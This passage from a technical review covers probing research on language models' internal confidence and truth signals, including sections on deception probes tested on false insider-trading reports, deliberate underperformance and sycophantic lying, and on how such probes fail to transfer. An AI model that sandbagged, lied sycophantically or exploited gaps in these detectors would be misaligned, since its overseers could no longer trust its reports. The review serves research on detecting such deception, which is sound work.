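Steering at the last answer token had an effect, but steering at the first did not. This is consistent with correctness probes doing better at the last exact answer token than at the first. Still, the researchers left the last answer token out of their later analyses because it is part of the answer, so changing it could alter what the model takes the answer to be, and its confidence would change as a result. The line break after the answer carries no answer content. Correctness probes have about the same AUC at the last answer token and at the line break, so distinguishing the two positions requires an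 intervention.

### Tracing the path from the answer to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues then blocked attention between particular tokens and measured how often the first token of the rating changed. They used the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon, and a shorter one that asks for a number from 0 to 9.

| Blocked attention | Prompt | Ratings that changed |
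|---|---|---|
| From the colon to the question and answer | Both | About 10%, as in the control |
| From the colon to the line break | Long | No more than in the control |
| From the colon to the line break | Short | Up to 21% |
| From the line break to the answer | Short | About 20% |
| From every later token to the line break | Long | 20% |
| From every later token to the last answer token | Long | 50% |
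| The same, except that the line break can still read the answer token | Long | 20% |

With the short prompt, blocking attention from the line break to the answer had the largest effect at layers 22 to 28, while blocking attention from the colon to the line break did so at layers 30 to 36. This is the best evidence that information moves first from the answer tokens to the line break and then to the colon.

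The results for the long prompt are more mixed. Blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the tokens between them. Blocking every later token from reading the line break changed some ratings. Blocking all later tokens from reading the last answer token changed 50% of ratings, but only 20% when the line break could still read it, so much of the information can pass through the line break.

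The general pattern also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and for questions from BigMath, a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, only swaps from high-confidence into low-confidence cases had a clear effect. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the line break also worked, but ablation there had no effect. Probes detected information about confidence throughout the written reasoning, most of all at its end, so the model could have used other copies of that information when the line break was ablated.

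The researchers describe the assessment as automatic because it forms before the request for a rating. That seems right for their layout, but the prompt begins, before the line break, by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier. An ordinary reply has no such introduction and may continue past the answer with a comma, as in "Hartford, an iconic city". The experiments don't show whether the comma would play the same role as the line break.

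### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on human decisions. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that determined the choice, so a language model's stated confidence would reflect the probabilities it gave to the answer tokens as it wrote them. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer after the choice.

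The researchers summarized the answer's token probabilities in six ways, including their mean, their minimum and how much they varied. Together, these six measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activation at the line break explained a further 38% at its best layer. Steering, patching or ablating the activation at the token just before the answer had no effect on confidence, although that activation determines the probabilities for the first answer token.

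This is good evidence against the simplest first-order account, but it doesn't show that the model evaluates the answer independently of everything it computed while writing it. The six summaries cover only the tokens the model wrote, not how it divided the remaining probability among alternatives. Goldshtein and colleagues' results show that the wider output distribution can contain much more information about errors than such summaries. The line break could also hold an estimate of how well the model can answer this kind of question, which might have reached the answer tokens from the question.

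In a follow-up study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B whether its own trivia answers were correct and then let it answer again. The model labeled 98% of its correct answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

Among the wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48. Stated confidence reached 0.74, and a probe at the line break reached 0.96. Because every answer in this comparison was wrong, the probe's AUC measures how well it separates errors the model would notice from errors it would miss. The probe may not separate right answers from wrong ones as well.

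The line break also contained a little information about whether a second attempt would succeed. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new one was correct about a third of the time. The probe predicted which changes would succeed (AUC 0.61), while the model's outputs did no better than chance. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding AUCs were 0.77 and 0.57. Adding an estimate of P(IK), the chance that the model knows the answer, did not remove the probe's advantage on Gemma, so the signal probably reflects more than the difficulty of the question.

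Kumaran and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that a purely first-order system cannot recognize its own errors because it has chosen the answer it rates highest. Suppose a model assigns "Hartford" a probability of 0.4, "New Haven" 0.35 and "Boston" 0.25. "Hartford" is its best guess, but if the probabilities are accurate, that guess has a 60% chance of being wrong. A first-order system could report this, but it could not use the same probabilities to conclude that "New Haven" is a better answer.

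The follow-up also shows that the model holds the assessment elsewhere as well as at the line break. It uses $d'$ to measure how well the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, with 0 meaning that it cannot. In the patching experiment, damaging the answer tokens lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the loss, and restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered almost all of it.

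Ablating the line break alone had no effect. Ablating the last answer token at layer 27 left $d'$ at 0.82, and ablating both tokens at that layer left it at 0.31. Ablating the line break therefore has an effect only when the last answer token is ablated too, which suggests that the two tokens hold some of the same information.

### Stated confidence and correctness point in different directions

Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence predicted whether its trivia answers were correct with an AUC of about 0.7 in both studies, but stated confidence can be nearly useless in other models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Overconfidence also depends on how the model is asked to respond. The model in *Different Facets of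 Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to give a number.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for stated confidence and correctness in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to solve problems without mentioning confidence, and trained a linear probe to predict how many of 50 sampled solutions would be correct. Separately, they asked it to rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it, and trained another probe to predict the rating. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer.

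Two probes whose directions are at right angles can still give correlated scores. If two activation coordinates usually rise and fall together, a probe that reads only one will largely agree with a probe that reads only the other, even though the cosine between them is zero. Comparing single vectors might also miss a shared part of a signal that spans several dimensions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds that correctness probes work best with two to eight dimensions.

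Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten directions for correctness with ten for stated confidence. The two sets were almost as far apart as random ones. Removing all ten stated-confidence directions left 72% to 96% of the correctness probe's explained variance, and the best-matched combinations of the two sets had a correlation of at most 0.40. So the two signals overlap a little, but most of the information about correctness lies outside the stated-confidence directions.

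Miao and Ungar got a different result when they compared mean-difference directions instead of trained probes. The directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but it fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem afterward. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But they took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the wording of the task was enough to produce the reversal.

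These results may also not fully apply to the exact answer, because a probe at the end of the prompt can only predict whether the model will answer correctly. The angle between the directions for stated confidence and correctness could be different at "ford" or the line break after it.

Miao and Ungar showed that adding or subtracting the confidence direction moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems between 18% and 86%. They then used the correctness probe to choose how far to steer each rating. For Mistral-7B, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 35 percentage points to 3. The information needed for better ratings was therefore available before the answer, although the model's ordinary ratings did not reflect it.

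Stated confidence may instead depend on which answer the model has committed to. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to internal components whose effect depends on the answer the model chose but very little on whether that answer is correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kumaran in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct.

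*Not One Belief* trained a correctness probe on a model's first answer, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score followed the answer the model kept. A probe that detects errors in single answers may therefore partly track the model's commitment to an answer, and a user who persuades the model to keep a wrong answer could also raise that answer's score.

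## Whether shared and task-specific truth directions coexist, 2026

A probe that fails on a new task may have missed a truth signal that the new task shares with the training task. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work across many domains, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain may then pick up a mixture of these directions.

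### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water has the formula H₂O | Water has the formula CO₂ |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
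| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

They presented each statement as if the model had said it, and averaged the layer 33 activations over its tokens. A linear probe trained on one kind of truth worked well on the others. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

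Some of this transfer may come from how the researchers made the false statements. They had Gemini 3 Pro write true claims and then turn them into false ones, sometimes by adding "not", so the word probably appears more often in false statements. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a similar problem in TruthfulQA. A classifier using six surface features of each answer, without the question, predicted the truth labels with an AUC of 0.715, and removing the features related to negation lowered the AUC to 0.592. The ethical statements are a partial check on this cue because true ones can also contain "not", as when "This is not wrong" describes a good action.

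The two sets on lying gave very different results. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular option. They counted an answer as a lie if the model switched to the expert's option, and as honest if the expert had named the model's original choice. The model therefore agrees with the user in both cases.

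In the second set, which the researchers call expectation-inverted lying, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement violates that request, so they label it a lie and label a false statement honest.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUC of only about 0.55 on both sets. The labels in the second set are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0 there. A score near 0.5 means that the probe barely tracked literal truth under this prompt. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its output would give 0.72, so it did contain some information about literal truth.

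The failure on sycophancy is harder to interpret, because the label is correct only if the model still believes its first answer. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it was less confident. It may sometimes have been persuaded by a user who claimed to be a physics professor at Stanford. If so, a truth probe should give the new answer a high score. The researchers got similar results when they kept only questions where the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5, or only those it had first answered correctly. This makes persuasion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

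Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying better in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B than in the chat versions. Their AUC was 0.74 in both base models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat models. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison can't establish that, and in two Qwen models the change appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

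A probe trained on all the domains together, including both kinds of lying, did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a domain-general direction exists, even though probes trained on single domains don't find it.

### A cosine that accounts for the data

Their hypothesis also affects how to read the low cosine similarities that Azizian and colleagues found between probes for different tasks. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every number in an activation as equally important. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, and differences between probes hardly matter where the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues therefore use a weighted version, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

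$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

For example, take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot (-3)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = \frac{-8}{10} = -0.80$$

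which suggests that they nearly contradict each other. Now suppose that the two activation numbers are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. The weighted cosine is

$$\frac{100 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3 \cdot (-3)}{\sqrt{109}\,\sqrt{109}} = \frac{91}{109} = 0.83$$

The first number has a standard deviation of 10, so it typically moves either probe's score by about 10. The second has a standard deviation of 1 but moves the score by about 3 because of its weight. The probes therefore rank most cases similarly, even though they weight the second number differently.

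Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including some where the probe transferred almost perfectly. A low ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that two tasks have separate truth signals.

Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this close fit to future work, but part of the explanation follows from the formula. The weighted cosine is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data divided by the product of their standard deviations, which makes it the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the probe trained on the test domain is almost always right, another probe with strongly correlated scores will also do well.

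This makes the weighted cosine a good explanation of transfer but less useful for predicting it on an unfamiliar task. Training the second probe requires labelled examples from the new task, and those could be used to measure the AUC directly. The weighted cosine also depends on the second probe being accurate. If the high-variance number in the example had nothing to do with truth, the two probes would still agree, but both could be bad at detecting truth.

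Nor does the weighted cosine overturn Azizian and colleagues' direct tests of transfer, which didn't rely on cosines.

### One shared feature or several added together

The probe trained on all domains may detect a single feature that the domains share, or it may combine several narrower ones, much as Azizian and colleagues did when they summed the weight vectors of seven probes.

Suppose the mean scores of true and false cases differ by 4 units along the relevant direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Researchers train a probe on domains A and B, then test it on C.

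| What the model contains | AUC on A | AUC on B | AUC on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction shared by all three domains | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A separate direction for each domain | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the probe adds the directions for A and B with equal weight. The results on A and B are nearly the same in both rows, so only the result on the held-out domain clearly distinguishes the two possibilities.

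Adding many separate directions can lower the AUC, because each adds its own noise. With ten domains, the AUC in this example would fall to 0.81. But the drop would be small if each feature hardly varied outside its own domain, as might be true of a feature specific to sycophancy. The probe's high AUC on every domain therefore doesn't settle the question.

Ying and colleagues evaluated the probe with five-fold cross-validation, which holds out examples from each domain but not whole domains. The transfer results among the five kinds of truth do come from held-out domains, and they support a signal shared by those five, setting aside any surface cues they share. Evidence for a direction that also covers the two kinds of lying is much weaker. In the closest test, probes trained on several kinds of truth and tested on sycophantic lying had an AUC of about 0.6 in the chat models.

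The labels also make it less likely that the probe relies on a single simple feature. The probe has to give a true statement a high score after an ordinary request for a fact but a low score when the user has asked for dishonesty, which a feature for literal truth couldn't do. A feature for whether the statement meets the user's expectations could, but it would fail on the sycophancy set, where the model always agrees with the user. The model might have a more abstract representation of honesty that covers all these cases, or the probe might combine several narrower features. Ying and colleagues raise the second possibility in their discussion.

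### Removing general and specific directions

To look for both kinds of direction, Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed information from the activations:

1. They trained a probe on all domains and removed the part of every activation that lay along its weight vector.
2. They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this several times.
3. They did the same for directions that worked across smaller groups of domains.
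4. They then trained a probe on each domain separately, using the remaining information.

The first five directions all worked well across the domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, one of several deception scenarios from earlier work. After the shared directions were removed, most of the directions found on a single domain still worked there but were close to chance on other domains.

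This supports the claim that domain-specific information exists alongside whatever the general probes use. But the five general directions may not be five separate representations of truth. A trained probe's direction usually differs somewhat from the mean difference between true and false cases, so removing it can leave part of the same signal for the next probe to detect. A direction that works on only one dataset might also reflect how that dataset's false statements were written rather than a domain-specific notion of truth.

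In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for truth directions shared by some kinds of statement but not all. They used a method called LEACE to remove the linear information about truth in one of the five kinds, and then retrained the probes. This should have damaged every probe if all five kinds relied on a single direction, but left transfer among the other four unchanged if their directions were entirely separate.

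The result was in between. Probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own domain, but they now transferred to only some other domains, and which ones depended on the kind of truth the researchers had removed. The researchers then fitted a model in which each group of domains can share its own set of directions, and groups of three to six domains accounted for most of the signal. This estimate assumes that AUC above chance is roughly a sum of contributions from the shared directions, so the group sizes are less certain than the finding that the overlap is partial.

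### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues next tested whether adding these directions to the activations changed how a model answers factual questions. They used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 questions from SimpleQA Verified. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

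before and after steering. On average, the 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the specific directions made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and the general direction made it about 7% less likely. The general direction did affect the model, but the effect was in the wrong direction.

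The task-specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely. Their effect was larger when the model already favoured the correct answer, reaching about 0.10 among the most confident tenth of cases. They made little difference when the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

A general truth direction may still have a useful role in the model. Several of the specific directions came from factual datasets, so they were well matched to a factual test. The general direction also contained information about sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A fairer comparison would use several kinds of task, including some on which the factual directions had no advantage. The effects are also small compared with Marks and Tegmark's, whose truth direction strongly changed a model's verdicts on supplied statements. A model may use information about truth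 differently when it judges a statement than when it recalls an answer.

### Transfer to new kinds of deception

Research on deception provides some of the held-out tests that could help resolve the dispute. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) challenges the result on sycophancy. Pandey trained probes on prompts in which a user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question, then tested them on ordinary true and false statements. The AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

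These probes read the last prompt token, before the model replies, and the label is whether the user is wrong. That label is close to statement truth, so good transfer is less surprising. The two results can both be right, because this test includes prompts where the model goes on to correct the user, whereas Ying and colleagues studied cases where it gave in.

Pandey also found that the same attention heads were important for detecting a user's mistake and for judging a statement. Across twelve models, the two lists of top heads overlapped by 40% to 87%. When the user instead expressed an opinion with no correct answer, the model still used many of the same heads, but the resulting direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors.

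In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to fix probes that failed to transfer. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios, describing the activations by their first 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most. They then looked for a few of these components on which a probe trained on role-playing would also work on a new dataset.

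| Components available to the probe | False reports about insider trading (AUC) | Deliberate underperformance (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 100 components, probe trained on the new dataset | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The third row may be weaker evidence than it looks for a shared signal that the original probe had mixed with unhelpful features, because choosing the components with labels from the new dataset gives the method a lot of freedom. Suppose many components separate honest from deceptive cases in both datasets, but the direction of the difference in one is unrelated to that in the other. About half of the components would still agree by chance, and the search could select those. Testing on new examples from the same dataset would not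 reveal this. Indeed, when Yoo and Skapars chose components only by how useful they were on the new dataset, the role-playing probe did worse than chance on deliberate underperformance.

The second row is better evidence, because the language model chose components using only descriptions of the training data. This selection closed 78% of the gap to the third row on insider trading but only 25% on underperformance. So some transfer failures seem to come from probes that mix general and dataset-specific features, at least for this model and training set.

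Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found more support for specific signals. They trained probes to detect whether the system prompt told Gemma 2 9B to be honest or deceptive, varying the type of deception it asked for. Their standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. The best single probe raised this to 0.721, and choosing a different probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. They chose the probe for each dataset after seeing the results, so 0.797 overstates what someone could achieve on a new dataset. Still, nine of the ten datasets had a very strong signal of their own, since probes trained directly on them had AUCs of at least 0.993.

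Changing only the topic makes for a weak held-out test. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about geography, science or history transferred to the other two topics with an AUC of 1.0, but the three sets shared a template that the probes may have learned instead. A probe can also rely on the system prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may not contain deception, because the model answered correctly despite its instructions. The probe scored these examples the same as verified cases of deception, so it was apparently detecting the instruction to deceive.

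### Truth directions across layers

Ying and colleagues' main probes all use activations from one layer, which they chose because probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well there. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the choice of layer can affect the conclusion. They trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using tasks that require different amounts of work. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

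| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| F0, one fact | The city of Paris is in France | Early to middle layers |
| F1, negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers |
| F2, two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| F3, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers |
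| F4, five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany | Late layers |
| F5, two counts | Exactly 2 of these six cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late layers |
| A1 to A3, arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52, or longer sums | Late layers |

A model can check a city's location by retrieving a fact, but it has to compute a sum. Poulis and colleagues suggest that this is why the truth signal appears in later layers for arithmetic. A probe at one layer could therefore miss a signal that is present at another.

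They also found that the two-dimensional subspace proposed by Bürger and colleagues changes with depth. At layer 7, the negation-sensitive direction $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for the general direction $t_G$. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more and $t_P$'s share was declining.

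This matches the results for probes trained only on affirmative sentences. Between layers 4 and 10, their AUC was almost perfect on affirmative sentences but close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well.

Layer depth doesn't explain every failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed on negation even in late layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue that the model also matters, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Their probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

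But for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruct version. Some of the failures on this model might have disappeared a few layers later. Success also required only an AUC above 0.5, so the number of successful topics is weak evidence of how well the probes worked.

### Instructions and counting

The prompt can also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on a bare statement with probes trained on the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but leaving out the word "Answer" gave directions close to those for the bare statement. Replacing the question with a random sentence also shifted the directions,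 though less.

These comparisons use the ordinary cosine, so they may exaggerate the change. But the choice of cosine can't explain why the AUC also fell sharply at some layers when the researchers applied probes trained on bare statements to the new prompt.

Instructing the model to judge correctness also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on sums with one operation already transferred well to simple facts, with an average AUC of 0.96 at layer 25, which rose to 1.0 with the instruction. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly without the instruction but reached 0.96 with it. The instruction may therefore make the model represent the result more similarly across tasks. The improvement varied by model, and in the Gemma models mainly the counting probes transferred better to simple facts.

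Transfer failed when the model had to count. A probe trained on F3, which lists two cities, had an AUC of 0.57 on F4, which lists five. A probe trained on F4 itself reached 0.82, so the F3 probe missed a usable signal. In further tests, a probe's performance on its own task began to drop as soon as the list grew from two cities to three.

Poulis and colleagues attribute this failure to a shortcut in F3. A model can verify "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" by checking that both cities are in France, without counting. A probe trained on such statements might learn a feature for "all the cities match", which isn't enough to judge a statement that two of five cities match. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a truth signal common to both tasks.

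For the hardest sums, even probes trained on them did poorly in some settings. When the model was told to judge correctness, the probe for sums with three operations had an AUC of only 0.59 on its own task. Probes from other tasks are unlikely to do well if there is so little signal at the token they read. The harder statements are also longer, which may contribute to the difficulty, and the model could hold the relevant information at tokens before the final full stop.

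### From supplied statements to generated answers

Poulis and colleagues tested only statements supplied to the model. Ying and colleagues included some responses the model generated, but these involved lying or giving in to a user, and the researchers averaged over the tokens of each response. Neither experiment tested ordinary wrong answers at the exact answer tokens.

In the earlier *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues train probes on simple statements and test them on logical combinations of those statements, exam questions, and trivia answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues describe the transfer to logical variants as strong and to question answering as weaker. They suggest that question difficulty may explain the gap, but the two kinds of test also differ in subject, format and, for trivia, who wrote the answer.

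The results on exam questions still support a shared signal. Probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUC than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. Azizian and colleagues found the reverse for generated answers, where a task's own probe did best. The researchers supplied both the right and the wrong options in the exam test, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of probes trained on simple statements extends to a model's own mistakes.

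For trivia, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and kept those that the probe scored above 0.5. This kept 80.3% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%. These figures imply that about 93% of the correct answers were kept, but also about 65% of the wrong ones. A different cut-off might give a better balance.

The answers were short, so the final token that the probe read was probably at or near the end of the exact answer. But these figures pool answers to different questions, so differences in question difficulty could explain all of the improvement.
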